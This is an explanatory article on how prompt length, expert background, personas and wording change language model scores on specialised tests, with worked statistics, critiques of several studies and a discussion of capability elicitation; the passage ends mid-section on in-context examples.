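# How Prompt Length and Background Information Change Language Model Scores on Specialised Tasks, and What This Means for Capability Elicitation

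## What a prompt contains and what a test score measures

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Hospitals, law firms and laboratories now use these models for work that once needed a specialist, and researchers test them on specialist questions to find out how far to trust them. The usual test asks a model several hundred questions with known answers and reports the share it gets right. That share depends partly on the model and partly on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions, background and examples the tester adds. Several experiments have found higher scores with longer prompts, and changing only the layout can also change scores, so a reader who wants to know what a model can do also needs to know what prompt the tester used.

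### One question, five prompts

The table uses an invented question from clinical chemistry as an example. Much of the calcium in blood is attached to a protein called albumin. A patient with little albumin can have a low total calcium even when the part that matters to the body is normal, so doctors often adjust the total before interpreting it. Each row of the table adds something to the row above.

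| Prompt | Text added |
|---|---|
| Bare question | A patient's total serum calcium is 2.05 mmol/L and albumin is 28 g/L. Is the calcium low? |
| With instructions | You are assisting a hospital doctor. Work through the problem before you answer. |
| With domain background | Adjusted calcium = total calcium + 0.02 × (40 − albumin). The normal range is 2.20 to 2.60 mmol/L. |
| With worked examples | Total 2.00, albumin 24: adjusted 2.32, not low. Total 2.10, albumin 44: adjusted 2.02, low. |
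| With a required answer format | Finish with a line that contains only ANSWER: YES or ANSWER: NO. |

The adjusted figure is 2.29, so the calcium is not low. A model that compares the raw 2.05 with the normal range gets the question wrong.

The terms for how many worked examples a prompt contains come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several (typically 10 to 100 in that paper). All three use the same model without retraining.

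Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that examples may bring in new knowledge or show the expected style of answer. The two examples in the table do both, since a careful reader could work out the equation from them even without the background line. Brown and colleagues found that style mattered in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't show that the answer must be exactly one closing word, so a model may produce a good continuation that is marked wrong. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples. With a fill-in-the-blank layout, it scored 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several. Because the zero-shot prompt used a different layout, these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the layout and how much from the examples.

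### Length, reasoning and the software around the model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and testers measure prompt length in tokens. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. GPT-3's was 2,048. *You don't need long context* (2026) says that many current leading models have windows of about 256,000 tokens or more, and that even 16,000 to 50,000 tokens can hold an elaborate literary work. But a model's reasoning can get worse well before the prompt reaches the limit, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the point where the decline becomes unacceptable the effective context window.

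Many current models also write reasoning tokens, which are working written out before the final answer. Testers can usually set how much reasoning a model does. More reasoning generally improves results at a higher cost, though the improvement varies by field, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. With more room to reason, a model may also recall the calcium adjustment unaided, in which case the background line adds little.

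Some tests require more than a single reply, and the model may have to search files, run code, look at the result and try again. The software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns is called a harness. Before each call to the model, the harness assembles the full prompt from the instructions, the history so far and any outside material. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) treats this process as the main influence on the quality of each response. A harness can also break, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may appear to lack an ability because of the harness or an ambiguous task.

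### Three kinds of added text

The equation in the table appears in textbooks, so a model trained on a large part of the public web has very likely learned it. The background line then works as a reminder, because the model may not use the equation when given only the bare question. Suppose instead that the hospital's laboratory has fitted an equation to its own patients and keeps it in an internal handbook. A prompt that includes this equation gives the model information it lacks and could not work out by reasoning. If the tester pastes in the handbook's page on courier parking, the prompt gains a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text. Padding is irrelevant text or blank space that a tester adds only to make a prompt longer.

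Brown and colleagues' results are fair evidence that a model can have information and not use it. They gave GPT-3 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with no documents to consult. It answered 14.6% correctly when the prompt held only an instruction, and 29.9% when the prompt also included examples of other questions with their answers. The examples did not supply the answers to the test questions, so most of the extra correct answers presumably came from what GPT-3 had learned in training. Their tentative explanation is that the questions differed in kind from what the model was used to.

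A long prompt can hold any mixture of the three. For example, the tester might paste in the handbook's whole chapter on calcium, in which one sentence gives the local equation, four pages repeat standard physiology and another page lists delivery times. If the score rises by ten points, the equation may be responsible, or the physiology may have reminded the model to adjust for albumin at all. If the score stays flat, the equation may have helped while the other pages did harm. The tester can't distinguish these explanations by counting tokens. The same text may also need to be sorted differently for different models, because a paragraph that is new to one may be only a reminder to a later one whose training data included it.

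### From a reply to a score

A reply to the calcium question may run to several paragraphs, but it must be given a single mark. In most large tests, a program looks for an answer in the expected form and compares it with the key. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical rule. The program took the first number in replies to arithmetic problems, so "probably 375 and 376" became 375, and the first capital letter in replies to multiple-choice questions. Parseability is the share of replies from which a program can extract any answer. However well a model understands calcium, it can lose marks because the program can't extract its answer. For answers that no simple rule can check, testers often use a second language model as a judge, with a written marking scheme. The International Network advises them to compare the judge's marks with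 human marks on a representative sample.

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, as in screening. Suppose a model reads 100 blood results, of which 20 are truly low. It flags 25 as low and is right about 15 of them. It also classes 70 normal results correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of truly low results that it flagged, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 67%. A model that answered "not low" every time would still reach 80% accuracy, but its recall would be zero.

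### One model, three scores

In a second invented example, a tester gives one model 100 specialist questions. The model gets 41 right with the bare questions and little reasoning. It gets 55 with instructions, domain background and a fixed answer line, and 60 with that same prompt, more reasoning and a calculator. The model is identical in all three runs, so each score belongs to a configuration: the model version together with the prompt, reasoning setting, tools, harness, budget and scoring rule. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that when published research makes a claim about a model's capability but omits these settings, the claim is really about a testing configuration.

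Chance also plays a part. Had the tester drawn another 100 questions of the same kind, the scores would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures how much. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For 55 out of 100 it is about 5 percentage points (pp, the plain difference between two percentages). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 45% to 65%. The formula assumes independent questions. Where many questions concern the same passage of text, the true error can be much larger, and on one reading test Miller found it to be three times the simple figure. It also does not suit marks that take fractional values, such as an F1 score for each answer, for which Miller computes the error from the spread of the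 marks themselves. Published errors often look too small: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software understates them by 40 to 60%.

Is the rise from 41 to 55 real, then? If two separate sets of 100 questions had produced the two scores, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 pp, and the 95% interval would run from just above zero to 28 pp. The tester used the same questions both times, however, and can make a paired comparison, question by question. Say that 20 questions went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. The gain is still 14 pp, but its standard error drops to 4.9 and the interval narrows to between 4 and 24 pp. Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard in both runs. In Miller's notation the variance of the difference is

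(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

and the last term, the covariance, grows with the agreement between runs A and B about which questions are difficult. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired case to one candidate who sat this year's exam and another who sat last year's, which may have been easier.

The evidence for the further rise from 55 to 60 is weaker. If 12 questions improved and 7 got worse, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 pp to a gain of 13 pp. More questions would narrow it, and so would averaging repeated answers to each one, since a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Wang calculates how large a difference must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The threshold is 11 pp for an unpaired comparison, 8 pp with pairing,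 and between 2 and 4 pp with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. These methods can't show why a score rose. The step from 41 to 55 changed the instructions, the background and the answer line together, and separating their effects would require further runs with one change each.

### Capability and elicitation

Performance is what a model scores in one configuration. Capability is what it could do under suitable conditions, and testers can only infer it from performance. Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Better prompts are one method. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists giving the model tools, choosing the best of several replies, and using software that guides the model through repeated attempts.

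The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it reaches with better elicitation. In the invented example, the gap is 19 percentage points for the bare questions and 5 for the middle configuration, with the uncertainty already described. Underelicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves a substantial gap.

Institutions use the term "elicitation" differently. The International Network says that elicitation need not aim at the upper limit of a model's ability, only at the level relevant to the purpose of the test. Its guidance also notes that a US draft calls the work "performance optimisation". NIST announced the release of that draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the level by what a motivated bad actor could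 achieve with comparable effort, and concedes that there is no clear stopping point because further improvement is always possible. A measured gap is therefore a gap to the best attempt so far. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated attempts, but still presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

These definitions fit poorly when the prompt supplies background that the model lacks. If the laboratory's private equation raises the score, the tester has learned what the model can do with the handbook, and it seems a stretch to say that the model already had the ability. Which score is relevant depends on whether the model's users will have the handbook.

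In 2019, researchers were already using a model's input text to tell it what task to do, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, but the results fell far short of those from retraining. With GPT-3 in 2020, a few examples in the prompt were enough to match or beat retrained models on some tasks. On some of these tasks, GPT-3 did far worse without the examples, so a test with only an instruction would have missed much of what it could do. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote reasoning steps into the examples, and eight such examples gave Google's PaLM 540B the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Kojima and colleagues used no examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% but lowered its score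 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

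## Experiments that compare short and long prompts

In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, one added sentence raised a model's score on one test and lowered it on another. *Effects of Prompt Length on Domain-specific Tasks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Willard, 2025) tests much shorter and much longer versions of whole instructions on nine specialist tasks. It concludes that long prompts generally help and that short ones can hurt performance. The published figures are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right.

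### Nine tasks at three lengths

Liu and colleagues took the tasks from earlier papers. In one, a model classifies monetary policy statements as hawkish (pointing to higher interest rates), dovish (pointing to easier policy) or neutral. In others, it spots sarcasm, names the emotion in a sentence, judges the sentiment of financial text, sorts conversations by topic, or identifies the intent behind a user's message or a search query. They describe the radiology task as extracting abnormal findings that correspond to codes in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. An engineering task concerns the performance of technical systems, such as network delay.

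The default prompt for each task, except the engineering task, came from the earlier paper. The short version had less than half as many tokens and typically gave only the name of the task. The long version had at least twice as many tokens as the default, and added requirements, background knowledge and experimental conditions. The engineering task had no published prompt, so its default already listed the hardware, the software version and the test environment. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. They averaged precision, recall and F1 across the answer classes, weighted by class size.

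| Task | F1, default prompt | Change with long prompt | Change with short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | 0.51 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| User intent | 0.61 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Conversation topic | 0.56 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Query intent | 0.84 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Sarcasm | 0.66 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Emotion | 0.48 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.67 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Technical system behaviour | 0.42 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
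| Disease detection | 0.86 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Mean of all nine | | +0.038 | −0.042 |
| Mean without query intent | | +0.033 | −0.043 |

All nine scores rose with the long prompt and all nine fell with the short one. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all nine would rise only about once in 500 attempts, so this would be fair evidence of a real effect if the figures were sound. But Liu and colleagues don't report a significance test, the spread across the ten runs or the number of questions. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test, and the gains of 0.01 on three tasks could easily be noise. The experimental sections also don't name the model or include any of the prompts, so nobody can repeat the work.

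Human experts don't always agree with each other, but Liu and colleagues treat an F1 of 1.0 as human-level understanding, and conclude that models still struggle even with long prompts. In the radiology study behind one of the nine tasks, *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024), two people labelled the same 100 reports. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

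### An F1 score that cannot occur

For query intent with the default prompt, the table in Liu and colleagues gives a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.84. They take the low recall as a possible sign that the model misses positive cases. In fact no model could produce these three figures together. For a single class with precision P and recall R,

(P + R)/2 − F1 = (P − R)² / (2(P + R))

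The right-hand side is never negative, so F1 can't exceed the arithmetic mean of precision and recall. Averaging over classes with the same weights, or over ten runs, preserves the inequality. The highest possible F1 for this row is therefore (0.48 + 0.10)/2 = 0.29. The reported F1 is also too high for the other two versions of the task. It is 0.92 for the long prompt, where the maximum is 0.37, and 0.80 for the short prompt, where the maximum is 0.25.

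One other entry in the table narrowly fails the check. Disease detection with the short prompt has an F1 of 0.77, just above the limit of 0.755. The table lists its precision as 0.74, but the stated fall of 0.08 from 0.83 gives 0.75. If 0.75 is correct, rounding could explain the remaining gap.

The query intent figures probably came from the paper that Liu and colleagues cite for the task. In *LLM-based Weak Supervision Framework for Query Intent Classification in Video Search*, Javadi, Gampa and colleagues (2024) had people label 800 searches from a streaming service and compared several models with a simple word-matching system. Claude 3 Sonnet improved on that system by 47.60% in F1, 9.56% in precision and 83.74% in recall. As rounded decimals in the same order, these are 0.48, 0.10 and 0.84. If this is the source, the row contains relative gains under the wrong headings, and correcting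 the headings would not turn them into scores. It is also hard to see why new runs with a long or a short prompt would score within 0.10 of all three numbers, as they do in the table.

Other default rows also match earlier publications. The disease detection scores of 0.83, 0.89 and 0.86 are GPT-4o's in the radiology study by Wei and colleagues, but they come from a task where the model picks diseases from a list of 13. On the ICD-10 task that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o scored 0.92, 0.95 and 0.93. The default scores for user intent and conversation topic equal published results for GPT-4. At least some of the default rows are therefore probably older results from several models. If the long and short runs used yet another model, the "change" columns mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of switching models.

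Without the impossible row, query intent, the average gain from long prompts drops from 0.038 to 0.033 and the average loss from short ones stays at about 0.04. The remaining doubts about where the other defaults came from matter more than this small change.

Javadi and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on the query task itself. They started with a baseline prompt for Claude 3 Sonnet, then added a request for a confidence level, then definitions of each category with steps to follow, and finally examples. The unweighted F1 was 0.9%, 2.8% and 4.1% above the baseline after the first, second and third additions. These are relative gains on one model from 2024, but at least the model, the data and the order of the additions are known.

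### What else changes when a prompt grows

Even a flawless version of the nine-task experiment could not answer its main question, because the long prompts contained more information as well as more tokens. Shortening a prompt likewise removes information. The radiology prompt for the list-based task gives the 13 permitted disease names, excludes findings that are only likely or possible, and specifies the answer format. The scoring rule accepts a disease only if it exactly matches a name on the list. A short prompt that only named the task would omit the list, and a model that wrote "enlarged heart" instead of "Cardiomegaly" would lose the mark despite having read the report correctly. This could explain the largest loss in the table, 0.09 on disease detection, but that cannot be checked without the prompts.

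The same difficulty affects work on images. TIIF-Bench, a test of programs that draw pictures from text, has short and long versions of each prompt, and it reported that accuracy varies with length. *Imag-Eval* (2026) re-examined the pairs and found that in more than 90% of those analysed, the long version also asked for more things to appear in the picture. For example, one short prompt asks for a cup to the left of a pig, and its long version adds details such as texture. Extra text of this kind makes the task harder, whereas the background in a specialist prompt should make it easier, so longer prompts can go with lower or higher scores depending on what the extra text does.

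When researchers have tested several prompt lengths, most of the gain has tended to come from the first increase. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures how useful image captions are for answering questions about the image. Replacing a short prompt with a simple one improved accuracy by 33.8% on average across 25 categories, and replacing the simple prompt with a long one added 0.35%. The simple prompt reached 99% of the long one's performance at 70% of the length. Since the second increase in length added so little, the first gain seems more likely to have come from adding something the task needed and the short prompt left out than from length itself.

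The value of explanations also varies within a single study. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (2026) tested nine kinds of prompt for classifying climate-related social media images under five headings. For "type", a short prompt with only the class names and instructions was the most accurate. Explanations or examples improved results for the other four headings, raising accuracy by 0.3 for "consequences". Context has much smaller effects when it adds little to what is already clear from the input. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the effects of individual prompt components on an OpenAI model's identification of gratitude in online posts. Adding opening lines to explain that the text came from social media or Reddit did not change F1.

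### A four-arm comparison

To separate the effect of length from that of content, a tester needs four versions of each prompt: the question alone, the question with relevant background, the question with irrelevant text of equal length, and the question with the same background condensed. In the calcium example, the relevant background could be an 800-token chapter on interpreting calcium results, and the irrelevant text could be 800 tokens from the handbook on courier deliveries. The condensed version could give the chapter's facts in 80 tokens. The table shows two sets of invented scores.

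| Version of the prompt | Score if content helps | Score if length helps |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 50% | 50% |
| Relevant background, 800 tokens | 58% | 58% |
| Irrelevant text, 800 tokens | 46% | 58% |
| Same background, 80 tokens | 62% | 50% |

A tester who ran only the bare question and the long background would see a gain of 8 pp in both cases. In the middle column, background raises the score by 12 pp whether the prompt is long (58 against 46) or short (62 against 50), and the extra length lowers it by 4 pp. In the right-hand column, the courier text raises the score as much as the chapter does, so the facts add nothing. Real results could fall between these. If background added 12 pp in the short prompt but only 5 pp in the long one, the model probably had trouble finding or using the facts among the other text.

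For the comparison to work, all four versions need the same instructions, the same answer line and the same position for the added text. Someone who knows the subject should check that the condensed version keeps every fact and doesn't make the answer more obvious, since a summary that states the equation outright is a stronger hint than a chapter that mentions it on page three. The irrelevant text must not contain clues. If one question in five switches between right and wrong from one version to another, the experiment needs roughly 480 questions for the 95% interval around an observed gain of 4 percentage points to exclude zero. Liu and colleagues report a gain of about that size.

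Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) used several versions of a prompt to classify interview passages. One had instructions and a list of categories, the next added definitions, another added background, and a separate concise version replaced most of this with a summary. No version added irrelevant text of matching length. SciPredict tests the same question with and without expert background, and padding experiments lengthen the prompt without adding information.

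### Technical vocabulary

A tester can also make a prompt's wording more technical while barely changing its length. Specialists might expect this to help, because "sepsis" gives a doctor more information than "infection". In *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, Schreiter (2024) tested the idea by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives in exam questions with more general or more specific words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Schreiter gave each word a specificity score based on its place in that hierarchy and its number of meanings, and replaced a third, two thirds or all of the eligible words.

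Four models answered the altered questions: Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL. The questions came from the science, medicine and law parts of MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam), from GPQA (a set of PhD-level science questions) and from GSM8K. Schreiter calculated 24 correlations between specificity and accuracy, one for each combination of model, test and word type (noun or verb). Five were statistically significant, all of them negative. Three of these were for verbs in GSM8K and ranged from −0.78 to −0.89. Each correlation was calculated from only ten averaged points.

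The results don't support the idea that technical wording raises scores. They are less informative about whether it lowers them, because replacing words can change the question. In one of Schreiter's examples, "poodle" replaces "dog", which narrows the meaning. The program that identified the intended sense of each word was right 79% of the time in a check of 50 samples, so some replacements probably made no sense in context. The largest fall that Schreiter highlights for nouns, 0.154 for Mistral Large 2, came with replacements of *low* specificity, which suggests that the substitution itself lowered the score.

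Schreiter also proposes a best range of specificity for each model. The evidence is a count of correct answers at each level, which will peak wherever most of the questions are. Showing that a model does better in that range would require the share of questions it answered correctly at each level.

### Expert personas

Many guides recommend opening a prompt with a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist." The line adds no facts about cardiology, so any gain in accuracy would come from better elicitation.

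Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a general expert role, and with more specific roles chosen by two automatic methods. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each answer out of five on six qualities and was not shown which prompt had produced it. Accuracy was 4.05 both with no role and with the general expert role, and slightly lower with the specific roles (3.99 and 4.01). Depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to as much as 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to between 4.51 and 4.72.

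The answers with specific roles were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Automatic judges can favour long answers, so part of the gain in depth may reflect this bias. Averaged over all six qualities, the best role method scored within 0.01 of using no role. Roles helped a little on requests for advice, particularly in medicine and psychology, but hurt on requests for explanations.

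Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) similarly found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic tests with fixed answers. Personas of experts from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did. Co-author Lennart Meincke said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected a great deal from personas when language models first appeared, but that personas matter less today.

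Javadi and colleagues got the one clear gain from a more elaborate method, which combined the answers of three personas for each video search. Choosing the personas at random lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's unweighted F1 by 4.35% compared with using no persona, while using a separately trained program to choose them for each search raised it by 3.27%. The program was trained on labelled searches and the system pooled several answers, so the improvement can't be credited to the persona text alone.

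### A survey of prompt properties

*What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, ACL 2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 150 papers and blog posts on prompting. It sorts their recommendations into 21 properties, such as politeness, clear objectives and good examples, and counts the papers that support each one for different kinds of task. Unlike many meta-analyses, it does not combine effect sizes, so it can't show how much a property raises accuracy. The counts also leave out studies that found no benefit.

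The property closest to prompt length is "token quantity", which nine papers on reasoning and question answering support. Do and colleagues define it as giving the most useful information in the fewest tokens. A tester could improve a prompt's score on this property by adding a missing definition or by deleting a page of repetition, so the nine papers are not evidence for longer prompts as such.

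They also ran their own experiment, adding phrases to prompts from four question sets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GSM8K. All prompts told the model to answer step by step. Adding "Please" raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on CommonsenseQA from 76% to 83.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 55% to 45.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had been trained to reason at length, scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations of phrase and test, the same in two and half a point higher in one. Its largest drop was on CommonsenseQA, from 88.5% to 71%, when the prompt included both "Please" and a sentence asking the model to reflect on its prior knowledge.

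The scores move in steps of half a point, which is consistent with 200 questions per test. With that many questions, a score of 76% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so many of the smaller changes are within chance. The 17.5-point drop is too large for chance to explain, and it came from a sentence that sounds like good advice. Do and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's training included so much step-by-step reasoning that the extra phrases made the prompts unlike those it was trained on.

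A further experiment gives some support to the idea that training determines how a model responds to wording such as "Please". The researchers retrained one version of Qwen on 2,500 instructions with "Please" added to each, and another on the same instructions without it. Adding "Please" to the test prompts then raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in the first version and 2.75 in the second.

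## Experiments that give or withhold expert background on the same question

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison than Liu and colleagues did. It gave 15 models the same 405 questions with and without background chosen by experts, and published each model's scores. Accuracy rose for all 15, by about 3 percentage points on average. Experiments on other tasks have found much larger gains, no gain and sometimes losses.

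### Predicting the results of recent experiments

Each question in SciPredict describes a real experiment in physics, biology or chemistry, and the model must predict the result. Specialists took the experiments from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. Sehwag and colleagues also switched off web search. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 28% require a number within an accepted range, and the rest require a written answer. Gemini 3 Pro marked the written answers against the experts' criteria. Using GPT-5.2 to mark them instead made no significant difference.

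One question compares white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys. Researchers measured how readily they fed close together and how well they solved puzzle boxes, and the white-faced capuchins did worse on both. According to the background, white-faced capuchins are less known for using tools, and the group that includes brown capuchins shows notable social tolerance. A reader who had never heard of capuchins could probably choose the right option from those two facts. Another question asks how well three copper catalysts break down hydrogen peroxide. Its background is mostly about the demand for greener rocket propellants, which doesn't help rank the catalysts.

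The specialists took some of the background from the same papers as the answers. Scientists usually know their results by the time they write an introduction, so part of the gain may come from hints about the answers in the background.

Sehwag and colleagues tested five conditions. Averaging the scores of the 15 models gives the figures in the table.

| Condition | Text added to the experiment and the question | Mean accuracy |
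|---|---|---|
| No background | None | 19.5% |
| Expert background | Facts chosen by specialists | 22.5% |
| Self-written background | Facts the model wrote before answering | about 19% |
| Both | Expert facts and the model's own | 21.3% |
| Filtered background | Expert facts, minus those the model already knew | 20.2% |

### The size of the gain

The gain from expert background ranged from 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached the highest score, 27.3%, with the background.

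For a single model, a gain of 3 pp is hard to distinguish from chance. At 20% accuracy, one run of 405 questions has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 405), or about 2 pp. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for a 3-point gain would run from a loss of 2.5 pp to a gain of 8.5 pp. Comparing scores on the same questions narrows this interval. If the background changed whether the model got a question right on one question in ten, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.6 pp and the interval would run from roughly zero to 6 pp. Sehwag and colleagues also averaged three runs for each of the two main conditions, which narrows the interval slightly more. Their error bars cover only variation between runs, not between questions.

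The agreement between models is stronger evidence. By chance alone, all 15 scores would rise only about once in 33,000 attempts. But the models' results are not independent, because every model received the same questions and the same background. A gain of 3 pp is about 12 of the 405 questions, so background that revealed the answers to a dozen questions could have raised every score. The agreement makes it very likely that this background helped on these questions, but it is weaker evidence of how much expert background would help on another set.

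The gain also depended on the type of question. Averaged over the models, it was 5.2 pp on multiple choice, about 2.8 pp on written answers and zero on numerical questions. Background like that in the capuchin example can indicate the direction of a result but will rarely give its size. Without background, seven of the models scored below 25% on multiple choice, the rate expected from guessing among four options when only one is correct.

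Many of the questions may be close to unanswerable, in which case a list of established facts would not help much. A separate group of specialists, about three quarters of them with doctorates, attempted questions matched to their expertise and rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They rated 200 of the 405 questions 1 or 2 out of 5 and answered only 10 of those correctly.

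The specialists gained almost nothing from the background. They answered 82 questions correctly without it (20.25%) and 85 with it (20.99%), one more in each of the three sciences. The specialists and the models followed different procedures, so this doesn't show that background helps people less than it helps models. The specialists answered each question a second time after seeing the background, and may have been reluctant to change their first answer. Sehwag and colleagues include a sample response in which a physicist gives the same figure both times and already cites earlier papers in the first attempt.

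### Background the models wrote themselves

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that background written by the models themselves usually lowers accuracy, but the evidence for "usually" is thin. Compared with no background, self-written background lowered the scores of at least eight models, by as much as 4.9 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3.5 points and five other models' scores by less. On average, scores fell by about half a point, and each model apparently had only one run in this condition.

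Some models also seem to have been marked on fewer questions. For example, Qwen 3 32B scored 13.75% in chemistry with self-written background, which is 11 out of 80, but the test has 102 chemistry questions. Its other scores in this condition also imply that about a fifth of its answers are missing. If the model failed to produce usable answers to those questions, its published score is too high. Whatever the reason, this model's scores can't be reliably compared between this condition and the others.

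The comparison with expert background gave more consistent results. Every model scored lower with its own facts than with the experts'. Adding the models' own facts to the experts' lowered scores for 13 of the 15 models, and the average change across all 15 was a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The models seem to have been poor at judging which facts would matter, and agents that write their own skill files may have the same weakness.

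### Restating what a model already knows

To test which of the experts' facts each model could already recall, Sehwag and colleagues turned the facts into about 1,350 short questions. The share answered correctly ranged from 72% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 95% (Claude Opus 4.5). In the filtered condition, they left out every fact that the model had recalled correctly.

Models scored an average of 2.3 pp higher with the full background than with the filtered version, and 13 of the 15 did better with it. The filtered version was only 0.7 pp better than no background. Sehwag and colleagues infer that restating facts a model already knows helps. If so, most of the 3-point gain came from reminders and only a small part from new information. Gains from reminders fit the usual meaning of elicitation.

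This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the full background is longer than the filtered one and also contains more facts. No condition replaced the removed facts with irrelevant text of the same length. For the strongest models, the filter removed nearly everything, so the experiment came close to comparing a full background with none.

The label "known" is also weak evidence that a model will recall a fact when it is needed, because it means only that the model correctly answered a question about the fact, and the question can contain clues. For example, one of the facts for an experiment on injured tendons is that a certain peptide blocks a protein called Piezo1. A model might well answer correctly when asked which protein the peptide blocks, or guess from the wording, but still not recall Piezo1 when given a prompt about tendons. It might also answer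 the same question correctly once and fail the next time.

The single run adds to the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 1,277 of the 1,344 facts tested, so its filtered background contained only 67. Those facts can bear on at most 67 of the 405 questions, yet the model scored 2.9 pp higher with them than with no background, a difference of about 12 questions. A few of the facts may have made the difference, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. OpenAI's o3, with a similarly short list, scored 1.2 pp lower than with no background.

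### Background the model cannot work out

Background can make a much larger difference when the task depends on it. In SciCode, a 2024 test of programming for scientific research, background written by scientists raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the component problems from 26.0% to 35.4%. Newer models may already have learned much of this background in training.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built tasks for *Ignorance or Incompetence?* that training on public text would not help with. Most depend on arbitrary private rules, such as dividing by 235 instead of the usual 240, which are in a file of a few kilobytes. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent in the Claude Code harness, attempted each of 15 tasks five times with the file and five times without it. The instructions, identical in both conditions, told the agent to apply common conventions if it found no in-house specification.

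It passed 68.0% of the attempts with the file and none without it. On one task, Tian and colleagues also tried a file with plausible but wrong rules, and all five attempts failed. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come merely from having a file to read.

The zero follows from the design, since Tian and colleagues chose answers that nobody could work out from the task alone. The 68% is more informative, because the agent still failed about a third of the time when it had the rules. Qwen3.6-Plus, in a different harness, passed only 22.7% of its attempts with the same files. In SciPredict, by contrast, the strongest models' knowledge already covered over 90% of the supplied facts by the researchers' measure, which leaves much less room for background to help.

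### Examples that displace a formula

Correct and relevant text can also lower a score. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 calculation tasks from five fields. In one task, the model must work out the surrounding temperature and the rate of cooling from a cooling object's temperature readings, then use Newton's law of cooling to predict when the object will reach a given temperature. The model answered 50 versions of each task with no examples and 50 with ten examples. Each example gave the inputs and the correct answer but not the working.

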